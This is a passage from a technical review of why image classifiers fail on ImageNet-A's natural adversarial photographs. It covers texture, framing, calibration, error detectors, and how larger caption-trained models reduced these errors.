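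Hoak and colleagues identify the texture in a real photograph by comparing the classifier's output probabilities with the row of values for each texture and choosing the closest match. By this method, over 90% of ImageNet-A pictures have a texture other than the usual one for their correct label. In up to 60%, the texture is the usual one for the wrong label the classifier gave.

The method infers the texture from the classifier's answer, without examining the surface itself. When ResNet-50 is 99% confident that a squirrel is a sea lion, the method chooses whichever texture most often gets the label "sea lion", whether the fur, the water or the animal's outline caused the error. For a set of confident mistakes, the inferred textures are therefore almost certain to mismatch the correct labels. Hoak and colleagues checked the method by asking ten graduate students to choose the texture in ordinary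 ImageNet pictures from four options. The students agreed with the method 61% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Agreement was above 90% for "hairy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed". The check did not cover ImageNet-A, where the classifier's answers are much less reliable.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also dispute the original finding. They point out that the pictures in the 2019 experiment had texture on the background as well as the object, and the "texture" often included recognisable parts of things. They instead removed one kind of information at a time, either smoothing away surface detail while keeping edges, or cutting the picture into a grid and shuffling the squares to destroy shape. With texture smoothed, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. It kept 83% when they shuffled a coarse grid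 of nine squares, but only 28% with a grid of 36, which breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. People, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second, kept 76% with the finer grid, and a ResNet-50 with a more modern training procedure kept 62%.

These results make texture a less likely general explanation, but they don't rule it out for ImageNet-A. Burgert and colleagues mostly used pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with great confidence. Several cues probably agreed in those pictures, whereas they may conflict in a natural adversarial image. Hendrycks and colleagues got a more telling result when they tested a possible remedy, a network trained on pictures whose textures had been replaced with those of paintings. This training should have made texture useless as a cue, but the network did only 0.13 percentage points better on ImageNet-A than an ordinary ResNet-50.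 Either texture causes few of these errors, or this training leaves the network open to other misleading cues in the same pictures.

### Size and position of the object

A standard classifier shrinks a photograph and keeps a square from the middle, 224 pixels on each side. A distant bird may then cover only a few dozen pixels, and an object near the edge may be partly cut off. Taesiri and colleagues measured how much this framing affects accuracy. They resized each picture to 36 scales and cut out nine squares at each scale, centred on the cells of a three-by-three grid. They counted a picture as correctly classified if the classifier was right about at least one of the 324 versions.

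ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 0.21% with the standard crop to 66.68% with the best of 324 crops. It still reached 55.68% with the best of only the 36 most useful crops. AlexNet, the oldest network in the comparison, rose from 1.75% to 31.37% with 36 crops.

So many attempts would also help someone who was guessing. With 200 possible labels, the chance that at least one of n independent guesses is right is

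1 − (199/200)ⁿ,

or about 17% for 36 guesses and 80% for 324. ResNet-50's 66.68% is therefore below what blind guessing would achieve, and we can't take it as proof that the network recognises two-thirds of the objects when they are well framed. The result with 36 crops is better evidence because it is more than three times the guessing rate. For the remaining third of the pictures, ResNet-50 never gave the right label at any of the 324 framings, so bad framing alone cannot explain those errors.

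Choosing the best crop also requires knowing the answer. Taesiri and colleagues tried a more realistic method, which briefly retrains the network on each test picture until it gives consistent, confident answers for 16 random crops. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0.00% to 1.31%, and that of a network with stronger training rose from 7.97% to 13.61%. Enlarging the centre of every picture worked better for ResNet-50, because objects in ImageNet-A tend to be near the middle. Taesiri and colleagues found that framings around the centre could produce correct answers for about 25 percentage points more of the pictures than framings around the worst off-centre position. In most of the other collections they tested, the difference was one to five points.

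Enlargement alone accounts for little of the gain from cropping. When Li and colleagues enlarged the whole picture, ResNeXt-101's accuracy rose by less than two points, compared with 29 points from cropping. Enlargement helps most with the smallest objects. Among the 868 pictures in which the object's longer side was between a sixteenth and an eighth of the frame, doubling the size of the crop raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 7.60% to 27.53%.

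Zooming in can also remove useful context. It did not help CLIP, a model trained on a large collection of pictures and text from the internet, which seems to need some background to identify an object. ImageNet-Hard contains pictures that CLIP misclassified at every framing. The best classifier on it, EfficientNet-L2, scored 39%. A language model compared its wrong answers with the correct labels and classed 60.6% of the errors as confusions between unrelated things, such as a llama and a plectrum. ImageNet-Hard includes sketches and artificially damaged pictures, so not all of these are natural adversarial images, but many gross errors clearly remain even with good framing.

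### Overgeneralised concepts

A classifier may also respond to the object but apply its label too broadly. Hendrycks and colleagues found that thin radiating lines could produce the label "harvestman", a long-legged relative of spiders, and that metal could produce "sundial". Networks extended "tricycle" to bicycles and even circles, and "digital clock" to keyboards and calculators. These cues, too, were good enough in training. If few other ImageNet pictures contain thin lines spreading from a small centre, a network can identify harvestmen without learning anything about their bodies or joints.

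Geirhos and colleagues describe the same effect with artificial images. Standard networks confidently label certain abstract patterns "guitar", although people see no guitar in many of them. The networks generalise beyond their training pictures, but in a way nobody intended.

For ImageNet-A, this account rests mostly on people looking at errors and finding a resemblance. Since nearly any two pictures share some line, curve or surface, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the account. An experiment like the one with the feeders would help, for instance by adding radiating lines to unrelated photographs and counting how often the classifier's answer changed to "harvestman".

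One of Hendrycks and colleagues' examples fits none of the explanations neatly. In successive frames of a swimming alligator, the classifier's answer jumped between unrelated classes. Other pictures of the swimming animal got the labels "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". The water, the animal's skin and its size in the frame presumably changed little between frames. If any of them had been a strong cue for a particular wrong label, that label should have persisted. It seems more likely that no label had much support and that small changes in the image determined which one the classifier chose.

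### Counting the causes

To say how common each cause is, someone has to record which features are present in correctly classified pictures as well as in errors. Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) did this in *ImageNet-X* for all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's ordinary validation set. Trained annotators compared each picture with three typical ones of the same class, which were pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the highest confidence. They then ticked any of 16 differences that applied, including pose, background, lighting, a smaller object, an unusual texture and an object partly hidden behind another. The researchers used the annotators' written comments to identify the main difference in each picture, and calculated for each factor

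error ratio = (error rate on pictures with the factor) / (error rate on all pictures).

A ratio of 2 means that a classifier is wrong twice as often as usual. For a vision transformer with 84% overall accuracy, the ratios were highest, between 2.02 and 2.11, when the object had an unusual texture, was partly hidden or was an unusual subtype of its class (such as a minivan among cars). The study covered 2,200 models, and much the same factors misled even those with very different designs and training. This fits the finding that natural adversarial images transfer between classifiers.

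A factor with a high ratio can still account for few errors. Texture was the main difference in only 283 pictures, subtype in 586, and obstruction by another object in 80. Together these pictures make up 1.9% of the set and, at about twice the usual error rate, only about 4% of the transformer's errors. Pose or background was the main difference in 29,774 pictures, nearly 60% of the set. Classifiers handle both relatively well, but these pictures probably contain far more of the errors because there are so many of them.

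The good result for background does not necessarily contradict Li and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. In ImageNet-X, a background counts as different if it does not match three typical pictures, so a dog on a new lawn might qualify. ImageNet-A contains pictures selected for fooling a classifier, and its backgrounds are often much stranger. In ImageNet-X, "texture" refers to an object's unusual surface, such as that of a shorn sheep, and not to a classifier's preference for texture over shape. Some of the ratios may partly reflect bad labels, since Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that the original ImageNet labels were least accurate for the same factors that gave the best models trouble.

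The annotators ticked an average of 2.4 differences per picture, and some occurred together, such as colour with pattern and a larger object with a partial view. The proposed causes of errors on ImageNet-A overlap at least as much. A tight crop removes the background, along with any misleading texture in it, and makes the object larger, so an improvement could support any of three explanations. The stone ground that led to the label "stone wall" for a snake is both a background and a texture. Because the causes overlap, the 17 points that ResNet-50 gained from losing the background, the 56% it reached with the best of 36 crops and the 90% of pictures with a mismatched texture cannot be added together as shares of a total.

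One cue can cause an error in a particular picture, as the empty feeders show, but no single cause accounts for the whole set. Even with the background cut away by hand, the strongest network Li and colleagues tested was wrong about 40% of the time. In many errors, the network probably does respond to the real object, but less strongly than to a competing cue. When Li and colleagues made saliency maps for the correct label instead of the label the classifier chose, the maps often highlighted the right part of the picture.

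Luo and colleagues tested this idea by adjusting a network to detect a chosen target. They took VGG-16, an older ImageNet classifier, and added a layer in the middle that strengthened or weakened each of 512 learned features according to the target. With a moderate adjustment, the network became better at detecting the target in natural adversarial images, even though its original features had not changed. It also produced more false alarms when the target was absent, and a stronger adjustment increased them further.

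Training a network to ignore one misleading cue can likewise make it more vulnerable to others. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on pictures with randomly altered colours. The networks became less sensitive to colour and brightness but more sensitive to pose. Blurring the training pictures reduced errors associated with unusual textures but also increased those associated with pose.

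## Why confidence scores and automatic checks miss the errors

When a network responds to the squirrel in a photograph but more strongly to something that suggests a sea lion, the formula that turns its responses into probabilities often still gives "sea lion" a high confidence score. Many automatic checks rely on that score, so they can miss the error. Other checks use a second network, but it has usually been trained on much the same pictures and makes many of the same mistakes.

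### How a misleading cue produces 99% confidence

For each label k, the network's last layer produces a raw score zₖ, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax formula converts the raw scores for all K labels into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)].

Here exp(z) means e to the power z, where e ≈ 2.718. exp(z) is always positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

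Suppose a classifier has only three labels and receives two photographs of the same fox squirrel. In the second, something in the background raises the raw score for "sea lion" from 0 to 10.

| Label | Raw score, plain photograph | Probability | Raw score, misleading photograph | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox squirrel | 5 | 94.6% | 5 | 0.7% |
| Sea lion | 0 | 0.6% | 10 | 99.3% |
| Jeep | 2 | 4.7% | 2 | 0.03% |

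The network gives "squirrel" a score of 5 in both photographs. In the first, that is enough for almost 95% confidence. In the second, "sea lion" leads by 5 points, which the exponential turns into odds of about 148 to 1. With 1,000 labels, a label needs a larger lead to reach 99% confidence, about 11.5 points if the other 999 labels tie. Training encourages large leads because the loss −log pₖ keeps falling as the correct label's lead grows, even when the network already classifies the picture correctly.

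Only the differences between scores affect the result. If we subtract 9 from every score for the misleading photograph, leaving 1, −4 and −7, "sea lion" still gets 99.3%. A picture unlike anything in the training set might produce low scores for every label, but softmax discards that information. The formula also has no term for "none of these". Engineers can add such a label, but Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials* that a neural network then needs extra training pictures of things outside the list. Those pictures can cover only a small part of what might turn up.

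### Calibration error

A classifier is well calibrated if its answers at 60% confidence are right 60% of the time, and likewise at every other level. To measure how far a classifier falls short, researchers sort its N answers into bins B₁ to B_M by confidence. They then compute the expected calibration error, given here as in Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*:

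ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|.

|Bₘ| is the number of answers in a bin, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average confidence. If half the answers come at 60% confidence and are right 60% of the time, while the other half come at 90% and are right 70% of the time, the error is ½ · 0 + ½ · 20 = 10 percentage points.

The bins are necessary because overconfidence in one range can cancel out underconfidence in another. *Artificially Intelligent Vision Systems are Overconfident, Like Humans*, from the research group of Don Moore, a psychologist who studies overconfidence, reports an example. The group paid 100 online workers to photograph objects in and around their homes, so no system could have seen the resulting 1,208 pictures before. Systems from Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon and Google and human participants labelled the objects and gave a confidence for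 each label. Other people then judged the labels by estimating how many people would report seeing the thing named.

The systems looked very well calibrated overall, averaging 46% confidence and 44% accuracy, but on labels with at least 80% confidence they averaged 90% confidence and only 63% accuracy. The human participants did little better, with 94% confidence and 70% accuracy on their most confident labels. The scoring may have been harsh on the systems, which produced labels such as "indoor" and "font" where people wrote "remote" and "buttons". Even so, these were ordinary household photographs that nobody had selected for causing errors.

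Calibration on ImageNet-A is much worse. The convolutional networks that Hendrycks and colleagues compared had calibration errors between 30% and 65%. To calculate these errors, they squared the gaps between confidence and accuracy, averaged them and took the square root, so large gaps count for more. The networks got few of the pictures right, so most of the gap comes from confidence in wrong answers.

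Some of this gap comes from the filtering. If a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 10,000 answers at 99% confidence, about 100 of them will be wrong, and those 100 pictures would make a test set on which the classifier is 99% confident and never right. So a terrible result on ImageNet-A doesn't prove that a classifier is badly calibrated in ordinary use. Good calibration there limits the number of confident errors, but it doesn't help anyone find them among the 10,000 answers.

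CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of the labels, was not used in the filtering and is much better calibrated on ImageNet-A. Jiang and colleagues measured 47.83% accuracy and an expected calibration error of 8.33% for one version, whose calibration error on ordinary ImageNet was 1.96%. They then tested five methods that adjust CLIP's predictions to unlabelled test pictures. All five raised accuracy on ImageNet-A, to between 49% and 59%, but also raised calibration error, to between 15% and 35%. In the four methods they examined more closely, most answers stayed the same, so accuracy on those pictures could not change, but average confidence rose by 9 to 30 points.

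To fix this, Jiang and colleagues divide all the raw scores for a picture by a number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax. In the squirrel example, T = 5 lowers the confidence in "sea lion" from 99.3% to 63.7%. They choose T separately for each picture, just large enough to restore the spread of probabilities that CLIP had before the adjustment. This brought calibration error on ImageNet-A back to between 8% and 11%. But dividing by a positive number never changes the order of the labels, so the classifier still labels the squirrel a "sea lion", with less confidence.

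Vision-language models that answer questions about pictures can also state their confidence in words. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that most of the models it tested were systematically overconfident. OpenAI's o3 was well calibrated on every task, and models trained to reason about images were generally better calibrated than the rest. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) reports that when noise or blur made three models, including GPT-4V, less accurate, their stated confidence did not fall at the same pace. These tests used visual puzzles and damaged images, so we can't infer from them how confident such models would be on natural adversarial images.

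*VL-Calibration* (2026) sorted 1,000 answers by hand and examined the causes of the wrong ones given with more than 40% confidence. Most often the model had described something that was not in the picture, or had misperceived something that was. In other cases it had relied on what is usually true instead of what the picture showed, much as a classifier labels a photo of a feeder "hummingbird".

### Answering only the confident cases

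Confidence scores that are too high could still be useful if wrong answers scored lower than right ones. Selective prediction depends on this ranking, because the classifier labels only the pictures on which it is most confident and passes the rest to a person.

Hendrycks and colleagues measure how well this works with a response-rate accuracy curve. For a response rate r, they take the fraction r of pictures with the highest confidence and compute the accuracy on those alone, A(r). At r = 100%, this is the ordinary accuracy. The area under the curve,

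AURRA = ∫₀¹ A(r) dr,

summarises the result in one number. If confidence carries no information, the curve is flat and the area equals the overall accuracy, a. If every right answer ranks above every wrong one, A(r) stays at 1 until r = a and then falls as a/r, which gives an area of a(1 − ln a).

One of the networks tested, a ResNeXt-101, got 5.85% of ImageNet-A right. The area under its curve of accuracy against response rate would be about 6% if its confidence scores were useless and 22% if they ranked its answers perfectly. Accuracy on its plotted curve never goes above 25%, whereas a perfect ranking would start at 100%. Even if the network had kept only its most confident answers, about three in four would still have been wrong.

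How many errors a threshold catches depends on how confident the classifier is when it makes them. Among the ResNeXt-50 errors that Li and colleagues describe, a rule that sends people every prediction below 80% confidence would have caught the snake at 32% and the lynx at 73%. A 90% rule would also have caught the stingray at 88%, but it would have sent people many more pictures that the classifier gets right. Neither rule would have caught ResNet-50's squirrel at 99%.

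### Detecting things outside the label list

An anomaly detector should flag pictures that have no correct label, such as the verdigris photograph, whatever the classifier answers. The simplest detector flags pictures when the classifier's confidence is low. It ranks them by the anomaly score −maxₖ pₖ(x), which Hendrycks and colleagues also used to build ImageNet-O.

To test it, they mixed the 2,000 ImageNet-O pictures with 10,000 ordinary ones from the 200 listed classes. For any threshold, precision is the share of flagged pictures that really are anomalies, and recall is the share of anomalies that the detector flags. The area under the curve of precision against recall is 100% for a perfect detector. A detector that ranks pictures at random has the same precision at every threshold, so its area is about

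2,000 / (2,000 + 10,000) = 16.67%.

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues reported a score of 16.2% for ResNet-50, slightly worse than chance. They had selected the pictures to fool a ResNet-50, so a poor score was expected, but the best of the other networks they tested, a vision transformer, reached only 24.8%.

Using the largest raw score in place of the largest probability made almost no difference. The area went from 16.1% to 15.8% for DenseNet-121 and from 20.5% to 20.6% for a large ResNeXt-101. Raw scores keep the information about overall level that softmax discards, so using them should have helped if softmax's division were the main problem. The unfamiliar pictures seem to produce high raw scores for some listed class already. A network with an extra branch trained to estimate the network's reliability did worse still, at 14.3%.

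Detectors have improved since then, though recent papers use a different measure. They report the share of outside pictures that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary ones. A random detector would accept 95% of the outside pictures too. *FA* (2025), which adapts CLIP using 16 labelled pictures per class, accepted 63% of ImageNet-O. Four earlier CLIP-based methods accepted between 67% and 84%. These results are clearly better than chance, but most of the outside pictures still pass as ordinary.

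The same detectors score far better on easier tests. On four older collections of wildlife, scenes and textures, *FA* let through 26% of the images on average. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) reports that another CLIP-based method let through 33% on four such collections, while the best detector built on an ordinary ImageNet classifier let through 53%.

One reason for CLIP's advantage is that it can compare a picture with any words, including words that aren't on the label list. Engineers can therefore supply the term that softmax lacks. They add a long list of "negative" labels for other things and score each picture by

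s(x) = Σ a(x, listed) / [Σ a(x, listed) + Σ a(x, negative)],

where a(x, label) is the exponential of the picture's scaled similarity to a label's name, the counterpart of exp(z) in the softmax formula. If the negative list contains "verdigris" and the picture matches it well, s(x) falls and the detector raises an alarm. With a larger version of CLIP, this method let through 24% on the four older collections, according to *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026).

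Rozumnyi and colleagues built a harder test from ImageNet's own validation pictures. They found 655 that show something identifiable but nothing from the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, that ImageNet labels "electric ray". They ran 21 detectors on eight classifiers and also tested vision-language models, some with negative labels. Every combination missed at least 51% of the pictures. Among the ordinary classifiers, which included DINOv3-7B, a very large recent network, the lowest miss rate was 64.4%. On the collection that Bitterwolf and colleagues assembled after auditing older tests, the lowest miss rate was about 17%.

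Just over half of the 655 pictures show close relatives of a listed class, such as another breed of dog. Mistaking one breed for another is much less serious than calling verdigris a jigsaw puzzle, so the 51% overstates the risk of gross errors. However, Rozumnyi and colleagues note that leading classifiers have no built-in detector for pictures outside the label list, and that people deploy models like CLIP without one.

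### Comparing several classifiers

Another check is to run two classifiers and ask a person to check the picture when they disagree. This works well if their errors are unrelated, because both will then rarely be wrong on the same picture.

Real classifiers often get the same pictures wrong. Han and Zhang (2024), in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, compared a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on a test portion of 15,000 ordinary ImageNet pictures. The ResNet-50 got 3,577 wrong and the transformer 2,786. If their errors were unrelated, both networks would have been wrong on about 660 pictures. Both were wrong on 2,225, which is 62% of the ResNet-50's errors.

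When two classifiers are wrong in different ways, their disagreement would still reveal an error, but Han and Zhang's counts do not separate these cases from those where both give the same wrong answer. How much comparing classifiers helps probably depends on the cause of the error. A second network would probably have given a different label to the swimming alligator, whose label changed from frame to frame. But Neuhaus and colleagues found four classifiers that all labeled empty hummingbird feeders "hummingbird", so comparing those four would not have revealed the mistake.

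Agreement between two models is a more reliable sign of a correct answer when the models are newer and less alike. Volkov and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g on ImageNet-A, a set of pictures chosen to mislead classifiers. Even on these pictures, the two models were usually right when they agreed. But they disagreed on 53% of them, and a rule that required agreement would have sent all of those to a person.

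### Training a second network to predict errors

Han and Zhang also trained a second network, which they call a mentor, to predict when the first would be wrong. The mentor receives the same picture and has two outputs. One imitates the first network's probabilities for all the labels, and the other gives the probability that the first network's answer is correct. Training minimises

L = α·Lᵣ + (1 − α)·L_d,

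where Lᵣ penalises wrong predictions of success or failure and L_d penalises poor imitation. The weight α grows during training, so the emphasis shifts from imitation to predicting errors.

Mentors trained on crafted images did better than those trained on ordinary pictures or on pictures damaged by, for example, blur or noise. This is probably because a tiny perturbation leaves a picture close to the point where the first network's answer changes. The final version, SuperMentor, is a vision transformer trained only on crafted images from a single method, with no colour value changed by more than one step in 255.

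Each mentor's score is the average of its accuracy on the pictures the first network got right and its accuracy on those it got wrong, so guessing gives 50%. The table compares SuperMentor with a rule that counts any answer above 70% confidence as correct. The first network is a ResNet-50 in both cases.

| Test pictures | Confidence above 70% | SuperMentor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 77.5% | 73.3% |
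| Damaged, average of four kinds | 73.2% | 69.0% |
| Crafted, average of four methods | 56.1% | 71.6% |
| Average of all 25 test sets | 65.1% | 70.4% |

SuperMentor has the best overall average of the methods tested, but its lead comes entirely from crafted images. On ordinary and damaged pictures, the plain confidence rule is better in every case. Confidence is therefore a useful warning of everyday errors, but it fails on images crafted or selected to fool classifiers.

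Han and Zhang then tested SuperMentor on kinds of pictures it had not been trained on. It scored between 69.6% and 71.0% on three sets of objects pasted onto new backgrounds, 62.2% on artistic renderings and 62.6% on sketches. The first result is encouraging, since misleading backgrounds cause many natural adversarial errors. But Han and Zhang give no figures for the confidence rule on these sets, and they did not test SuperMentor on ImageNet-A.

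A mentor might also be misled by the same cues as the network it checks, especially since SuperMentor started from a network already trained on ImageNet. Han and Zhang argue that the two have different weaknesses because they learn different tasks. Their evidence is a few heat maps. In one, the network being checked correctly labeled the picture "baseball" but responded mainly to the background, while the mentor responded to the ball's stitches. A few heat maps are not enough to establish the claim, and judging by Han and Zhang's own counts, much of what the mentor learned seems to apply to classifiers in general.

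On the 15,000 ordinary pictures, SuperMentor flagged 2,805 of the ResNet-50's 3,577 errors, or 78%. Given its average score of 73.3%, it must also have flagged about 32% of the correct answers, or roughly 3,600 pictures, so more than half of its alarms were false. It flagged 76.5% of the 561 pictures that the ResNet-50 got right and the vision transformer got wrong, although it had learned only from the ResNet-50's mistakes. Han and Zhang count this as successful generalisation to a second classifier. It would help anyone looking for pictures that are hard for many kinds of classifier, but for someone supervising the ResNet-50 these were all false alarms.

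## How far larger models and more training data remove the errors

Automatic checks would matter less if classifiers stopped making these errors, but in 2021 that seemed far off. Hendrycks and colleagues tested 27 networks on ImageNet-A that year, and the best classified fewer than 30% of the pictures correctly, compared with about 90% for ordinary classifiers on everyday pictures of the same classes. The table shows some of the results.

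| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| ResNeXt-101, larger version | 10.2% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

ResNet-152 has the same basic design as ResNet-50 and about three times as many layers, but it scored only four points higher. ResNeXt and Res2Net, which rearrange the convolutions inside each layer, and DeiT, a vision transformer, all did better than ResNet-152. This may be partly because they have less in common with the ResNet-50s used to select the pictures.

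### Remedies that did little

To compare training methods, Hendrycks and colleagues kept the design fixed and changed only how a ResNet-50 learned.

| Change to the training | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| None | 2.17% |
| Learning to recognise scenes first | 1.56% |
| Adversarial training, which uses crafted images | 1.68% |
| Replacing textures with those of paintings | 2.30% |
| AugMix: blending several altered copies of a picture | 3.8% |
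| Cutout: blanking out part of each picture | 4.4% |
| MoEx: swapping statistics of internal features between pictures | 5.5% |
| Mixup: blending two pictures and their labels | 6.6% |
| CutMix: pasting part of one picture into another | 7.3% |
| Learning from ten times as many labelled pictures first | 11.41% |

Several of these methods had worked well on artificially damaged pictures. The scene experiment tested whether a network trained on scenes would make different mistakes, since earlier research had found that such networks develop more detectors for whole objects and fewer for textures. The scene-trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

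The team also trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A and tested it on the remaining 20%. The model still classified less than 2% of the test images correctly, and the correct label was among its top five predictions less than 5% of the time. If a few misleading cues caused most of the errors, training on 6,000 correctly labelled examples should have helped. The result suggests that the cues vary a great deal from picture to picture, although 6,000 examples, about 30 per class, may also have been too few.

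Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better network designs were the most promising route. The evidence for this was less clear than it appears in the first table. DeiT-small's accuracy was 19.1%, more than four points higher than that of a Res2Net of similar size, but DeiT was trained with Mixup, which had improved a ResNet-50 by about the same amount.

### Learning from captions

The large gains came from networks that learned from captioned pictures, as CLIP does. Such a model has two parts, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers (a vector) and one that does the same for a text. Training takes a batch of N pictures with their captions and measures the similarity sᵢⱼ between picture i and caption j. For each picture, it then reduces

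L = −log [exp(sᵢᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢN))].

This is the softmax formula again, with the captions in the batch replacing a fixed list of labels. The loss is low when a picture is much closer to its own caption than to the others. The model can do the ImageNet tests without training on ImageNet's labels by comparing a new picture with phrases such as "a photo of a fox squirrel".

Captions may also weaken some shortcuts. Among millions of captions, some will mention both the hummingbird and the feeder, and some will describe a feeder with no bird. This is plausible, but none of the results below test it directly.

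ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) compares five models of this kind, which score from 69.3% to 87.3% on ImageNet-A. Bolya, Huang and colleagues raised the best score to 92.6% in *Perception Encoder* (2025), and Zhang, Dong and colleagues raised it to 93.2% in *MoE-ViE* (2026). The table combines results from the three papers. The "ordinary" column shows accuracy on ImageNet's own validation pictures.

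| Model | Parameters (billions) | Ordinary | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP-G | 1.8 | 80.4% | 69.3% |
| DFN-5B-CLIP-H | 0.6 | 84.3% | 79.6% |
| InternVL-C | 6 | 83.2% | 83.8% |
| Seed-ViT | 0.5 | 83.6% | 85.5% |
| EVA-CLIP-18B | 17.5 | 83.8% | 87.3% |
| CoCa | 1.0 | 86.3% | 90.2% |
| SigLIP2-g | 1.1 | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Perception Encoder G | 1.9 | 85.4% | 92.6% |
| MoE-ViE-H | 3.5 | 85.1% | 93.2% |

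Most of these models score higher on ImageNet-A than on ordinary pictures. This doesn't mean the adversarial pictures are easier, because the ordinary test uses all 1,000 labels, including those for closely related breeds.

The best models now score about three points above the estimate of about 90% for people, but that estimate is a rough one based on a few graduate students, so the lead means little. Wrong labels in the test set also matter at this level. MoE-ViE-H disagrees with the official label on about 510 of the 7,500 pictures. Li and colleagues found 127 unusable pictures in the set, and Volkov and colleagues estimated 433 bad labels. If the model disagrees with the official label on all the pictures in either count, it makes between about 80 and 380 real errors, or 1% to 5% of the set, depending on which count is used.

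So most of ImageNet-A is no longer adversarial for the newest models. Filtering a large new collection with MoE-ViE-H would still turn up pictures it gets wrong, but its score doesn't show how many photographs someone would have to search to find them.

### Data, size, resolution or overlap

Between 2021 and 2026, nearly everything about these models changed at once, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed to the gain. Some comparisons come close to isolating one factor.

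The effect of captions is clearest in small models. SigLIP-B, which was trained on captioned pictures, scores 45.1%. DeiT-base, a transformer of about the same size with the same input resolution, was trained only on ImageNet and scores 28.2%. Much of that 17-point difference probably comes from the data, although the training methods also differed.

Model size appears to matter even more. Zhang and colleagues trained two standard transformers on the same collection of captioned pictures, with 12.8 billion training examples each, counting repeats. The smaller one, ViT-B/32, scored 27.8% on ImageNet-A, no better than DeiT-base, while the larger one, ViT-L/16, scored 72.4%. The two were only 12 points apart on ordinary pictures.

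The larger network also divided each picture into smaller patches. A vision transformer turns each square patch into one vector. A picture 224 pixels square yields 49 patches if each is 32 pixels wide, and 196 if each is 16 pixels wide. An animal that fills a fiftieth of the picture may occupy a single 32-pixel patch or about four 16-pixel patches. The 45-point difference therefore reflects both the size of the network and the size of its patches.

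A further experiment by Zhang and colleagues separates the two better. In a "mixture of experts", each layer contains many small subnetworks, and a router chooses a few of them for each patch. This adds parameters without adding much computation or changing the patches. With 32-pixel patches, it raised accuracy from 27.8% to 40.4% on ImageNet-A and from 67.5% to 72.9% on ordinary pictures. The larger network gained only three points on ImageNet-A, so extra capacity helps much less once a model is already large.

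Raising the input resolution of an already strong model helps only modestly. EVA-CLIP-18B's accuracy on natural adversarial images rose from 87.3% to 88.9% when its input grew from 224 to 336 pixels across, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changed.

Bolya and colleagues made five changes to the training procedure, including larger batches, a different optimiser and a last stage of training at higher resolution, while keeping the data and the amount of computation fixed. Together, the changes added 2.1 points on ordinary ImageNet and 5.0 points to the average of six tests, which include ordinary ImageNet and ImageNet-A. They infer that accuracy on ordinary pictures depends more on the amount of data, while accuracy on unusual ones can also improve through better training. Further training on 22 million captioned videos then raised their largest model's accuracy on ImageNet-A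 from 91.2% to 92.6%, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures by only 0.2 points. Video frames often show objects half-hidden or at odd angles, which may be why they helped more with ImageNet-A.

The scores might also be too high because the models were trained on some of the test pictures. ImageNet-A has been online since 2019, and a collection of billions of captioned web pictures could easily include some of its photographs, together with their user tags. A model that had memorised such a picture would classify it correctly without being any better at recognising the same kind of object in other photographs.

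Overlap is unlikely to explain most of the gain. Zhang and colleagues' two transformers were trained on the same collection, so any test pictures in it were available to both, yet the larger one scored 45 points higher. This argument is somewhat weakened because larger networks memorise more. Results on ObjectNet are stronger evidence, because people took its photographs specially for the test, showing household objects in odd positions and against unusual backgrounds, so web captions are of little direct help. The smaller transformer scored 50.6% and the larger one 74.9%. To settle whether overlap matters, someone would have to search the training collections for copies of ImageNet-A pictures and recalculate the scores without them.

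### Hardening against crafted images

In 2021, adversarial training lowered the ResNet-50's score from 2.17% to 1.68%, but both figures are so close to zero that the drop could be due to chance. Clearer evidence comes from *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026), which tested 22 vision-language models, including six versions of CLIP that other researchers had trained further on crafted images to resist attack. These six averaged 34.17% on ImageNet-A, less than standard CLIP, although the two kinds scored similarly on ordinary ImageNet. The SigLIP2 models did best.

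The hardened models also did worse on RTA-100, getting 31.6% right. The set has 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading written labels stuck on them. These aren't natural adversarial images in the sense used here, because the scenes were staged, but nobody edited the photographs.

Jia and colleagues conclude that protection against computed perturbations does not carry over to natural variation. One possible reason is that hardening teaches a network to ignore the fine detail that crafted perturbations consist of, even though some fine detail helps it recognise a small or half-hidden animal. A high score for "adversarial robustness" may refer only to crafted images, and the model may be worse than its ordinary version on unaltered photographs.

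The team also tried to find where in CLIP the errors arise. They switched off the transformer's attention heads, which combine information from different patches, one at a time and measured the change in accuracy. For pictures with misleading text, certain heads responded strongly to the writing. For ImageNet-A they found no consistent pattern, so removing a faulty part is unlikely to fix these errors. Heat maps for cluttered ImageNet-A scenes showed that CLIP and its hardened versions responded to large, scattered areas, while SigLIP2 responded more to the object itself.

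### Errors that come from the test

Wrong labels also lower scores on ordinary pictures. According to *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025), recent models trained on captions score 83% to 85% on ImageNet's original validation set and 91% to 93% on a cleaner version.

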